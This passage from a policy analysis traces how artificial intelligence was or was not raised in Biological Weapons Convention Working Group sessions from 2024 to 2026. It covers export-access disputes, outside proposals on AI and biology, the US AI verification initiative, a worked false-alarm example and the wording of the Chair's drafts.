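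The statement does not mention AI. The British government may well have had it in mind, but the same two words would also cover gene editing or cheaper DNA synthesis, so it would be wrong to count the statement as a British position on AI. Another state may have been more explicit in one of the other 48 papers, but BWPP does not summarise their discussion of science.

### The science debate of August 2024

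The fourth session returned to science and technology, topic (b) of the mandate, on 21 and 22 August 2024. In his preview for CBW Events, *A return to scientific and technological developments* (2024), Guthrie mentioned AI only as an example, as he had a year earlier. The example was his own, so it does not show that any delegation raised AI.

The United Kingdom is again the state that comes closest to being on record as mentioning AI. In working paper WP.6, it gave examples of scientific advances that it considered relevant and worth reviewing. Guthrie does not list the examples, so AI may or may not be among them.

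In the debate, delegates mostly discussed the science mechanism and said less about particular technologies, according to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), a collection of that year's daily reports. They thought scientific review could help across the Convention, from verification to cooperation. The reports do not record anyone applying this idea to AI, but about a quarter of the discussion was held in private, and AI could have come up there.

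Delegates put much more emphasis than before on recording minority opinions in the mechanism's reports. The scientists' Trieste report described differences of view, but all the participants informally endorsed it as a single text. A real report on AI might include a formal dissent from one or more members, and nobody had yet tried writing one.

Most delegations that expressed a preference were now content with a hybrid. Guthrie explained that it gave them the elements they wanted, even if it also included some they did not. For many governments, much of the hybrid's appeal seems to have been that it was a compromise, although the InterAcademy Partnership had insisted that it was more than a political compromise.

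### December 2024: a lunchtime briefing and a draft decision

CBW Events' reports on the first six working days of the December 2024 session, from 2 to 9 December, do not mention AI either. The closest they come is in the debate on transparency, where the facilitators suggested a regular scientific review of the declarations that states exchange each year, because new developments could change what information is relevant. Such a review could eventually cover AI-enabled biodesign, though Guthrie does not report anyone proposing this.

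Delegates heard the results of the Trieste exercise in person on 11 December, more than nine months after the meeting. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Presentation of IAP 'Proof-of-Concept' exercise for a Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) advertised the session as a 90-minute side event at the UN in Geneva. Side events are not part of the official agenda, and statements made at them do not commit states.

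According to the InterAcademy Partnership's news item *BWC*, 26 people from countries including Australia, China, India and Pakistan attended the event in person, and more than 50 watched online. In the question session, representatives of Iran, Pakistan and others asked what roles an advisory board might have and what challenges it would face. The news item mentions no questions about AI, which seems to have served mainly as the example. McGrath was more cautious than the written report and told the audience that the idea needed further refinement.

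Two of the speakers linked the exercise more directly to the negotiations. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia was one of the facilitators working on the science mechanism. Peter Ahabwe of Uganda, a vice-chair in Trieste, had been listed as a facilitator in August. Both men could bring what they had learned to the official talks, but the public reports do not show whether any of the AI findings were raised there.

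By then the main text under negotiation was CRP.1, a proposal from Meyer, the Chair. He introduced it in plenary on 9 December, during the discussion of cooperation. It contained a draft decision to establish each of the two mechanisms, on science and on Article X, with terms of reference attached. CBW Events describes this structure and some of the disputed details without mentioning AI. The description is too brief to rule out a mention of AI in the terms of reference, but there is no evidence that any text under negotiation that month named it.

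Meyer asked states to adopt both mechanisms, whatever subjects the scientific one might later take up. CBW Events' *Plenary discussions of compliance and verification plus a new proposal draft* (2024) reports that a new draft appeared on 11 December, the day of the side event. The consultations stopped abruptly the next day, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024). States did not adopt the mechanisms, which left AI without a review body.

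## AI across the agenda in August 2025

States had still not adopted the science mechanism when the sixth session opened on 11 August 2025, so there was no expert body to raise AI with delegates. Delegates could raise it themselves under any of the session's five topics: cooperation, science, transparency, verification and national implementation. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a collection of Guthrie's daily reports, covers all five debates and attributes no remark about AI to any delegation.

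Guthrie himself mentioned AI once, in his preview of the science debate, CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025). As in earlier years, the example was his own, not a delegation's.

His reports are weak evidence that nobody mentioned AI, because he often leaves speakers unnamed and wrote that listing everyone who spoke on cooperation would take too much space. Several governments published their speeches. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, a catalogue of documents, lists a five-page South African statement on science, a Mozambican statement on all topics, and a four-page statement that Uganda delivered for the Non-Aligned Movement. UNODA (2025) lists others on science from Qatar and the Netherlands. AI does not appear in any of the titles, but speakers could easily have discussed it in a speech on "scientific and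 technological developments".

### The remarks that came closest to AI

Ireland and India made general points about technology that could apply to AI. Ireland made one on the afternoon of 14 August, recorded in a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). India made two on 19 August, one in its statement on verification (India, 2025) and one in a speech on national implementation (India, *Statement*, 2025). None of these three texts mentions AI.

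| Topic and dates | Speaker | Words used | Framing | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 13–14 August | Several unnamed delegations | "technology-agnostic" | Neither risk nor benefit | Keep the names of particular technologies out of the text |
| Transparency, from 14 August | Ireland | "capture technological developments" | Neither risk nor benefit | Review the forms that states fill in each year |
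| Verification, 18–19 August | India | "both opportunities and challenges" | Risk and benefit | Examine how scientific advances affect verification |
| National implementation, 19–20 August | India, introducing a joint paper with the United States | "lower the barriers for misuse" | Risk | Stronger national safeguards, with help for countries that need it |

The science debate was the obvious place to discuss AI, but it ran out of speakers by lunchtime on its second day. Many delegates had left to help their colleagues in the plastics treaty negotiations. Guthrie found that delegations mostly followed their general positions on the Convention. Those concerned with security stressed early warning of new threats, those concerned with development stressed the benefits for cooperation, and neither side criticised the other.

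The call for "technology-agnostic" wording was a response to the Chair's new rolling text, which named particular technologies in some paragraphs. Delegates feared that those names would look dated by the time a Review Conference adopted the text. Guthrie added that many analysts attribute the Convention's long reach to the fact that its definitions name no technology. That is a good reason to leave AI out of a definition of what is banned, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a list of subjects for scientists to study, because states can revise such a list much more easily than a treaty.

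China also gave a joint statement on science on behalf of itself, Brazil and Pakistan. UNODA lists it under the title of the Tianjin guidelines on scientists' codes of conduct. Russia submitted a short paper on principles for the science mechanism. Chile's paper on science focused on biosafety and biosecurity and is dated 18 August, four days after the debate ended.

In the transparency debate, Ireland was discussing states' annual declarations. Daniel Feakes, head of the Implementation Support Unit, had just explained that states last changed the forms slightly in 2011. Most of the current system dates from 1991. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the main contents as disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, national laws, biodefence programmes, research publications and vaccine plants. A company that designs proteins entirely on computers would not obviously have to appear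 under any of these headings.

Ireland saw value in reviewing the forms regularly, perhaps every five years, and earlier if a clear need arose. Iran wanted to delete the sentence proposing a review, arguing that the forms were already being updated without a new procedure. That is hard to reconcile with what Feakes had just said. Russia wanted new forms for military biomedical work that states carry out abroad and for plants that make animal vaccines.

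The most concrete request for a use of AI came from Meyer, the Chair, who suggested adding more languages to the online platform for the declarations. The platform can translate declarations automatically between the six official UN languages, and Meyer said adding others was now simple and, he thought, cheap. Modern machine translation uses AI, but his point was about access, and nobody in the transcript described the translation as AI.

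India asked whether traditional verification models would work for biology, and whether lists and thresholds were feasible. Inspectors of nuclear or chemical plants can compare the quantities of material that go in and come out. That is much harder with living organisms, which reproduce and die. India also wanted future work to address terrorists and other illicit actors, and to help distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. AI might help make that distinction, although India did not propose using it.

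The rolling text would have had the support unit compile factual information about the declarations. Iran insisted that this should exclude "open sources", meaning material from outside official channels, and others raised similar concerns under verification. This smaller dispute bears on AI because software that looks for signs of a hidden weapons programme would probably depend on such material, including scientific papers and commercial records. The United States, which would soon propose using AI for verification, said little on the afternoon of 14 August. Its delegate thanked the support unit for a background paper that was helpful "as we're getting up to speed".

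India's speech on national implementation came closest to the usual argument about AI risk. India warned that terrorists and other non-state actors "may have greater access to biological knowledge and tools than ever before". Chatbots and design tools would fit that description, but so would cheap DNA synthesis and scientific papers online. India was presumably introducing the paper it had submitted with the United States in December 2024. That paper listed optional measures for states, including monitoring of high-risk agents, a system for reporting incidents, and oversight of research with both peaceful and hostile uses. A government could extend that oversight to people who train biological models, but India did not suggest this.

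### Why importing states fear talk of risk

Article X gives states parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes, which seems to cover a biological design tool, the data used to train it and lessons in how to use it. But Article III bans helping anyone acquire biological weapons, so a government has to consider what a buyer intends to do.

Importing countries worry about what might follow a warning. If experts find that a design tool could help someone make a toxin, an exporting government might add the tool to its control list. When a vaccine institute abroad then applies for a copy, the licensing official cannot tell from the software how the institute will use it, because the same functions serve both vaccine and toxin work. Refusal is safer for the official, who may get the blame for approving a sale that goes wrong but probably not for a vaccine that nobody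 develops. The institute cannot easily prove that it has no hostile plans. If the warning is broad enough, the exporter can use it to justify refusing almost any applicant from a country it distrusts.

Data and training are even easier to withhold than software. A database owner can decline to register a user, or a course organiser can decline to admit a student, often without any government decision that another government could challenge. A country might therefore see its scientists fall behind without being able to cite a refused licence.

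The old dispute over Article X makes these fears more plausible. According to CBW Events, some delegations argued at earlier meetings that economic sanctions, which they call "unilateral coercive measures", and refusals of export licences for peaceful goods go against the article. A government that already faces sanctions has reason to suspect that a newly identified danger will become grounds for another restriction. It may also suspect that the exporter wants to protect a commercial lead.

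These countries have some backing in the Working Group's mandate, under which any measure the group proposes should be designed to support cooperation, research and development, "avoiding any negative impacts". A state that agreed the risk was real could still cite that phrase against a recommendation on AI safeguards that might limit access.

### Who made the access argument, and whether they meant AI

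The states most likely to make this argument about AI have all spoken about cooperation or technology transfer under the Convention. The following examples, from August 2025 and other occasions, do not name AI:

- **Non-Aligned Movement:** Uganda delivered the group's statement on 12 August, during the cooperation debate. Guthrie noted that it included a section on science but did not describe what that section asked for.
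- **Iran:** On 14 August it proposed that states' annual declarations should also report on their participation in cooperation projects. It later insisted that the group treat all parts of its mandate equally. Its 2023 paper on access to biological advances remained among the papers Guthrie listed as background.
- **China:** Its foreign ministry cites a 2016 proposal with Pakistan for a mechanism on export control and international cooperation. It also cites a UN General Assembly resolution that China proposed on peaceful uses of technology.
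- **Pakistan:** In the cooperation debate it revived its idea of "voluntary but assessed contributions" to a trust fund, to make the money more predictable. Some delegations supported this, while others feared that a target for contributions would become a ceiling.
- **India:** Its speech on national implementation asked countries with more experience, resources or technical capacity to help others build safeguards. That is a request for assistance with security, and it does not repeat India's 2023 warning that Article III must not become a pretext for blocking cooperation.
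- **South Africa:** In a statement made at some point after the Ninth Review Conference, South Africa took the view that Article X should promote states' right to exchange technology, equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes.

The African States Parties to the BWC set out the fullest version of this position at a conference in Nairobi three months after the session. Their *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties* (2025) claims a right of "equitable access to biological equipment, materials and technologies for peaceful purposes". It asks states not to use Article III to restrict transfers consistent with the Convention.

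The same declaration acknowledges that scientific developments are creating "unprecedented risks" and could lower the scientific and financial barriers to making biological weapons. It also asks all states parties for effective national export controls. African states therefore did not play down the risks to argue for access, and they accepted that a government may sometimes refuse a transfer. The declaration does not mention AI, but its position would apply to AI tools with little adjustment.

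### How exporting states reply

Exporting states answer that many materials and technologies with peaceful uses could also contribute to a weapons programme, and are hard to control. Article III obliges every state party to authorise transfers only for permitted purposes. Refusing a suspicious buyer can therefore be a way of complying with the Convention, and an exporter that approved every request in the name of Article X could breach it.

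They can also cite the help they already give. At the August session, Australia submitted a paper on its health security work in the Indo-Pacific. The main proposals for cooperation were a fellowship programme, a laboratory network and a biosecurity education network. Delegations received all three well. Any of these could teach scientists to use AI safely, but Guthrie does not report anyone suggesting it.

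Money could limit this kind of help. Potential donors want evidence that their contributions go to practical projects, and some delegations wanted recipient countries to pay part of a project's cost to give them a stake in keeping it going. Many others replied that even a small charge would deter poorer countries. Guthrie thought this was perhaps the sharpest disagreement in the cooperation debate. The disagreement would matter for AI too, because even a free model costs money to run.

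The exporters' legal argument is sound, but it does not address the importers' main complaint. Both sides accept that some transfers should be refused. They disagree about who should judge a buyer's intentions and whether a refused buyer can challenge the decision. General statements about the dangers of technology do not help settle either question.

AI changes the dispute in two ways. Anyone can download a freely released model, so an export licence may do little to stop a hostile user while still burdening an institute that follows the rules. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, which is a reason to be careful before release. An exporter of laboratory equipment who has doubts about a customer can cancel the next shipment or stop supplying spare parts, while the developer of a downloaded model may have nothing left to withhold.

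In August 2025 the fear of being denied access to AI was still mostly a prediction. Guthrie's accounts of the debates contain no complaint that anyone had denied a country an AI tool, a dataset or a place on a course. He wrote that delegates repeated their old differences on sanctions and export controls "without really moving the debate forward". In the science debate, some speakers acknowledged that promoting responsible innovation would underpin the right to peaceful uses, which offered a possible compromise. On that view, safeguards would make it easier to share technology, though an importing state might still ask who decides whether its scientists are responsible enough.

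### What outside groups proposed

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation based in Washington, held a side event on AI over lunch on 13 August, the day the science debate opened. It was the only event of the session known to have been devoted to AI. According to NTI (2025), it was one of two side events the organisation had planned for the session.

NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) says the event was meant to explore how states parties, companies and civil society could address risks where AI and biology meet, a field often called "AIxBio". The event promoted the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI launched to bring together experts, policymakers and industry. The forum had recently issued a statement calling on governments, industry, scientists and funders to protect biology against misuse. NTI mainly framed AI as a risk. It acknowledged "significant potential benefits"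 but warned of possible catastrophe, and it wanted technical and policy solutions, international best practices, and government incentives to adopt them.

The three advertised speakers came from the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Emerging Technology Solutions and Concordia AI, and none represented a government. Guthrie's account of the science debate does not mention the event or the forum's statement, so there is no sign that any delegation took up the proposals in the official meeting. Delegates may well have attended the event and discussed the proposals privately.

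A second group made more detailed proposals. INHR, which has a base in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue among experts from the United States, China and other countries, mainly about the safety of military AI. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biotechnology, whose members, including diplomats and other officials, took part as individuals. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 proposals, which 15 organisations endorsed. Four of the organisations are wholly or partly Chinese, including the Tianjin University centre for biosecurity research, and one is Indian. CNAS helped draft the recommendations but does not endorse such documents as an institution.

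Sixteen of the proposals concern what governments should do at home. They include safety tests for powerful general-purpose and biological models before release, a national contact point for AI and biosecurity, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The group wanted governments to begin with risks that could cause harm worldwide. It also suggested that companies help write codes of conduct, with the Tianjin guidelines as a precedent. China, Brazil and Pakistan had promoted the same guidelines in the Working Group, so codes of conduct may be one of the easier ways to bring AI into the official talks.

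The tenth proposal is likely to be harder for importing countries to accept. Under it, governments would analyse the benefits and dangers of different ways of releasing a model and consider when to regulate open releases. One option it includes is limiting access to the "weights" of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

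Such a limit might stop someone from removing a model's safeguards. It would also affect laboratories that depend on free models because they cannot afford to build or rent their own. The group says it wants to avoid unduly limiting technology, and it asks governments to weigh benefits as well as risks. But its 20 proposals do not include one for richer countries to provide poorer ones with tools, data or training. Its training proposals are about building expertise within each country, which does not address the access argument.

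The seventeenth proposal, which addresses the Convention directly, asks governments to consider creating "a process or mechanism" to give states parties expert support on the biological weapons risks associated with AI and other emerging technologies. The Working Group was already negotiating something similar. When Meyer asked delegations on 15 August what they most wanted to resolve, their most common answer was to establish the science and cooperation mechanisms. Guthrie does not connect this with the INHR/CNAS group, and the Review Conference had decided in 2022 to develop both mechanisms, well before the group existed.

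The finished recommendations are also unlikely to have influenced the August debate, because the group probably completed them after the session. The document is undated, but it refers to past meetings held "throughout 2025", including at least one at the Convention in Geneva. The group's members may have shared some of the ideas with delegates earlier.

During the consultations on verification, Russia pointed out that non-governmental observers had submitted more written material to the session than the states parties had. Other delegations thought the meeting would benefit if these outside experts could also speak in its interactive discussions.

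## The US proposal to use AI for verification

On 23 September 2025, a month after the August session, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also called on every country to stop developing biological weapons (Washington Times, 2025). The announcement was unexpected because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001, although it had softened its position by 2023.

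### What the United States proposed in New York

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He also said AI could be dangerous as well as very useful. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan to go with the speech. It also repeats an unconfirmed Geneva rumour that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. pressed for the passage late in the drafting.

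US diplomats raised the idea in October in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the general debate, the United States mentioned it in one sentence, saying that Trump had encouraged countries to join an AI verification initiative. On 22 October, the United States (2025) described the idea more broadly, and the wording changed again in Geneva in December.

| Date in 2025 | Occasion | Words used | Stated purpose |
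|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Trump's speech | "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" | Enforcement |
| October | First Committee, general debate | "a U.S.-led AI verification initiative" | Better enforcement |
| 22 October | First Committee, debate on chemical and biological weapons | "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" | Enforcement, verification and implementation |
| 15 December | US side event in Geneva | "possibly support eventual verification measures" | Mainly implementation, with verification as a later possibility |

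None of the New York statements explained what data the AI would read, who would build and run it, who would see the results, or what would happen after it reported a possible violation. The United States also told the committee it would introduce no resolutions that year, so other delegations had no US text on the idea to negotiate or vote on.

A third US statement made the proposal harder to interpret. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered on 27 October, predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements, but it also rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI" by international bodies. These positions are compatible if each country runs its own software. They would be harder to reconcile if countries shared a system, because those countries would have to agree on its data, testing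 and rules, which is a modest form of international governance.

China did not respond directly to the US idea. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides", without mentioning the US initiative. He discussed AI only in connection with chemical weapons, where China had held a training workshop with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A Chinese policy paper of 27 November, which Guthrie (2025) quotes in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group*, calls for a legally binding protocol with verification. China therefore wanted a negotiated system for all states parties, which a US-led initiative would not obviously produce.

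Civil society groups responded more directly. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, welcomed the attention to verification and thought AI could find patterns in research, production and public information. But she wanted states to define the purpose of verification before choosing tools. In her view, AI could add to declarations, consultations and on-site visits but could not replace them.

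### The December 2025 meetings in Geneva

The US mission in Geneva briefed several states parties on the proposal a few days before the Working Group's seventh session opened on 8 December. According to The Trench, they had low expectations after the briefing, and one thought the initiative had no substance or concrete vision, though it could keep people busy for a couple of years.

The United States did not submit a working paper on the idea to the session and had little chance to present it from the floor, because Meyer, the Chair, had barred general statements to keep delegates working on his draft report. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes a paragraph-by-paragraph reading of the draft. By the end of the third day, delegates had almost reached the bottom of page 9, according to CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025),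 and by Friday evening they were at the top of page 21 of 29.

A delegation could still have raised AI by proposing an amendment. Guthrie's accounts of the first and last days record no such proposal from the United States. They show that the US delegation joined the debate on science and refused to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, which it had supported in 2022. Someone may have mentioned the AI initiative on another day or in an evening session, and the UN recordings of the public meetings would be the best place to check.

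The Meeting of States Parties was scheduled for 15 to 17 December, but it met only on the first day because Russia blocked the agenda. Russia's earlier objections concerned how observers take part, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The United States presented its idea at a lunchtime side event on 15 December. It had chosen this format and announced the event before the official meeting collapsed. A side event was the safer plan after two years without a proper debate.

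The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists three questions for discussion, starting with "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. The Trench's author could recall only three earlier BWC meetings with a US speaker of that rank or higher. According to his account, DiNanno suggested that AI could:

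- improve the declarations that states exchange each year, and help governments collect the information and fill in the forms
- flag research that might be a problem
- monitor supply chains, detect a biological attack early and help investigators find out who was responsible
- improve the screening of DNA orders

DiNanno acknowledged that AI also raised political, legal and technical problems. He returned to verification in his last paragraph, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI. Officials from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described uses of AI such as drug development and real-time pandemic tracking. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, ensure that it worked and maintain people's confidence in it, the panel gave no substantive answer.

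The Trench had doubted the initiative from the start, so its judgement that the event offered very little may be harsh. But it quotes DiNanno at some length, and the quotations support its main point that the speech was mostly about implementation.

### The 2026 sessions

CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions do not mention the initiative. The reports are selective, but they cover other US positions on verification. In February, the United States wanted future talks on verification to focus on the ban in Article I and the duty to destroy existing weapons in Article II, while many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August, the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding", continuing a much older dispute. An AI system could have served either position, but Guthrie does not report the US delegation linking AI to them.

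The United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the morning meeting on 11 February, fits this pattern. In it, the US speaks only to make a small correction to a paragraph on staffing, and nobody mentions AI. However, the meeting did not deal with verification, so the transcript is weak evidence about the session as a whole.

AI came up alongside the official talks. The United Nations' *BWC Industry and AI* (2026) advertises a 90-minute side event on 12 February but doesn't name an organiser. On 20 and 21 August, UNIDIR (2026) and the Convention's support unit held two dialogues on the science advisory mechanism and how technology could support the treaty.

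### What AI could and could not do

Verification largely consists of comparing what a state declares with what others can find out. AI could speed this up, since software can read far more records than a few officials can. Suppose a government declares one high-security laboratory, but software that searches scientific papers finds a second institute working on the same dangerous pathogen. Trade data show that the institute has bought large fermenters, and a public database contains genetic sequences its staff uploaded. AI might connect these records in minutes instead of the weeks an analyst might need.

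As the Trieste experts had noted, such software would probably not reveal intent, and a vaccine project could leave the same trail. To tell the difference, other governments would need a reliable declaration to compare the records with. The present declarations are voluntary, and many states do not submit them. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for SIPRI, give figures from the Convention's support unit for the 189 states parties:

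| Record of declarations, as of mid-2025 | States parties |
|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 |
| Some years since 2020 | 76 |
| Only before 2020 | 18 |
| Never | 35 |

For 53 states, then, AI would have no recent declaration to check. It could still search other sources, but a missing entry would not show that a state had broken a rule.

Someone would also have to visit the institute, speak to its staff and perhaps take samples. Software cannot do this remotely, and the Convention gives inspectors no right to enter. Researchers have tested machine learning on surveillance video from nuclear sites, where it is easier to use because states have already agreed what to declare and what inspectors may see.

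If the government denied the accusation, the states parties would need a way to settle the matter. Under Article V, they are to consult each other, and under Article VI, they can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. Neither article covers how to treat a finding from AI. Two governments could run different models on the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Smith and colleagues warn that without agreed rules on data and testing, AI could deepen disagreements about compliance.

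### A worked example of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate screening tool would mostly flag innocent laboratories if violations were rare. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real tool.

Suppose there are 10,000 lawful laboratories and 5 that are secretly working on weapons. The tool catches 80 per cent of the violators, or 4, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful laboratories, or 100. Only 4 of the 104 flags, about 3.8 per cent, are correct. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate for lawful laboratories because these outnumber violators 2,000 to 1.

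The next table changes the false-alarm rate and leaves everything else the same.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Lawful laboratories flagged | Violators flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 28.6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The tool misses one violator in every row. In practice, setting it to flag fewer laboratories would probably make it miss more violators. If no laboratory were breaking the treaty, every flag would be false.

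Such a tool could still be useful to an inspectorate. About 1 in 2,000 of all the laboratories is a violator, compared with 1 in 26 of those flagged, and inspectors could visit 104 sites much more easily than 10,005. Without inspectors, the 100 innocent laboratories that were flagged might have no accepted way to clear their names, and a hostile government could publish the list.

The tool's real error rates would also be hard to check. To measure how many violators it catches, developers would need data on known violators, but there are few confirmed biological weapons programmes, and most date from before laboratories kept digital records. A government with a secret programme would also try to keep it out of the data.

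### More modest uses of AI

Smith and colleagues regard AI verification as largely conceptual and see more immediate promise in using AI to help states carry out their existing duties. They attribute missing declarations mainly to a lack of staff and continuity rather than political resistance. The official who compiles a declaration may need information from the health, agriculture, science and defence ministries, and often controls none of it.

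AI could extract the relevant facts from those ministries' files, compare them with last year's declaration and draft an answer for an official to check. If a laboratory on last year's list was missing from the new one, the software could flag this before the government sent the form. Smith and colleagues found that nobody had yet used AI for these declarations, although customs and financial authorities already use it for similar paperwork.

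They also discuss using AI inside laboratories. Many laboratories record electronically who enters, which samples people remove and how much material they use. Software could flag an unusual pattern, such as frequent withdrawals of one sample, for a safety officer to investigate. A false alarm here would usually lead to an internal check rather than an international accusation.

Export controls are more difficult. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available chatbots often misclassify products when given the control lists, because they mishandle the many conditions and exceptions. Models released since early 2026 may do better. Some companies instead use tools in which researchers answer a series of questions and difficult cases go to a specialist. A South Korean institute uses AI for a first classification of nuclear items, and Australia offers a public assistant on its defence export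 rules but warns that the answers may be wrong.

The paper pairs AI with distributed ledgers, shared records that make later changes easy to detect. A ledger could show that nobody had altered a declaration or an export certificate, but not that the original entry was true.

These proposals resemble DiNanno's list more than Trump's promise of a verification system. Using AI to help with declarations would probably be the easiest place to start, since it needs no new treaty and each government could keep control of its own data. But this would do little to expose a state determined to lie.

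### Trust, data and unequal capacity

Supporters of AI verification generally make limited claims for it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* accepts that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to, but argues that it could build trust by improving how states collect and compare information. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes the older methods of pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate for the range of possible threats.

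Fluegel (2025) made a political argument in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urging states parties to spend less time analysing the details of the proposal and more time using the unexpected opening. That was reasonable advice in early December 2025, when a US president had just endorsed verification. It is less persuasive after two sessions in which the US delegation does not appear to have followed up, because other governments cannot do much with a proposal the US has not explained.

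Trust is the most obvious difficulty, given Trump's promise of a system that "everyone" could trust. Guthrie asked whether countries would accept a global system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. He also pointed out that a government might train it on classified information, which could then leak. If the government kept that information secret to protect its sources, an accused state could not examine the evidence against it. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) therefore calls for systems that outsiders can audit, international standards and human judgement in serious decisions. These measures would make the system more credible, but they would require the kind of international agreement on AI that the United States had been reluctant to accept.

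Even if the developers were fair, the data could introduce bias. The software has more to flag in a country whose scientists publish a lot than in one that keeps its research secret, so it might direct suspicion at open societies and overlook closed ones. It could also flag missing digital records as suspicious, which would count against poorer countries that still keep records on paper.

Much of the useful data is proprietary. Companies have commercial reasons to protect laboratory and sales records, and Smith and colleagues note that the law may prevent a government from training AI on old export licence applications. Techniques that compare encrypted data without revealing all of it might help, but states have no common rules for using them under the Convention. Iran's objection to "open sources" in August 2025 suggests that even the use of public information would be contentious.

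Richer countries are also more likely to have the computers, cybersecurity and specialists to run such a system or challenge its results. A small state accused on the basis of another country's AI analysis might have to hire foreign experts to check it for mistakes. Smith and colleagues want states to treat digital capacity as part of cooperation under Article X and to budget for training and maintenance as well as the software. DiNanno's suggestion that AI could help governments fill in their declarations would suit smaller states, but The Trench's account of his speech includes no offer to pay for it.

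## How the Chair's drafts refer to AI

The United States promoted AI verification in speeches and at a side event, outside the Working Group's negotiations. Anything the group recommends on AI has to be in the Chair's draft report. Annex I of the 1 October 2025 version, which contains the recommendations on the group's seven topics, does not mention AI. It refers to "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase that covers AI, but nearly all the actions it proposes for states on those technologies are voluntary.

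### Sixteen drafts in 13 months

Meyer sent the rolling text to states parties on 28 July 2025, according to CBW Events, and the UN reissued it on 7 August as a paper for the sixth session. CBW Events lists 14 later versions, ending with Rev.7 of 27 August 2026. With the original text and the October draft, the total is 16.

| Version | Dates | What is known about its wording on technology |
|---|---|---|
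| Rolling text | 28 July 2025, reissued 7 August | Names particular technologies in some paragraphs; Guthrie does not report that AI was one of them |
| October draft | 1 October 2025 | In Annex I, "artificial intelligence" and "digital" do not occur; "emerging" and "converging" occur twice each |
| Seventh-session drafts (2) | 1 and 12 December 2025 | No reported reference to AI |
| Eighth-session drafts (4) | 16 January to 13 February 2026 | No reported reference to AI; fewer paragraphs before the section on transparency |
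| Ninth-session drafts (8) | 24 April to 27 August 2026 | No reported reference to AI in Annex I; delegates still disagree about codes of conduct |

The evidence for the versions after October is indirect, coming from Guthrie's reports and from unofficial UN transcripts of meetings at which Meyer read some paragraphs aloud. The support unit posted the ninth-session revisions on the session's web page, and a word search of Rev.7 could confirm that Annex I still does not name AI.

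The most significant change probably came between August and October 2025. The science section of the October draft names no particular technology, so Meyer appears to have accepted the August call for "technology-agnostic" wording. It is unclear whether he removed a reference to AI or had never included one.

### What the October draft would have states do

Each section of Annex I opens with the statement that the Working Group "recommends that States Parties consider and take action on" the measures listed. None of these measures would bind a state by itself. Seven passages in the BWC Working Group draft are relevant to AI, and they differ in who would act and how much they would do.

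| Paragraph | Subject | Operative words | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Vigilance over new technologies | "are encouraged to"; "are invited to" | Each state |
| 11 | Sharing views on opportunities and risks | "are encouraged to continue" | Each state |
| 12 | Foresight | "are encouraged to make voluntary use of" | Each state |
| 13 | National measures against misuse | "should take into account" | Each state |
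| 14 | Expert panels | "Task the Implementation Support Unit" | The support unit |
| 24(c) | Science in verification | "should be mandated to address" | A new working group |
| 26 | Trials of verification measures | "are encouraged, on a voluntary basis" | States, with industry |

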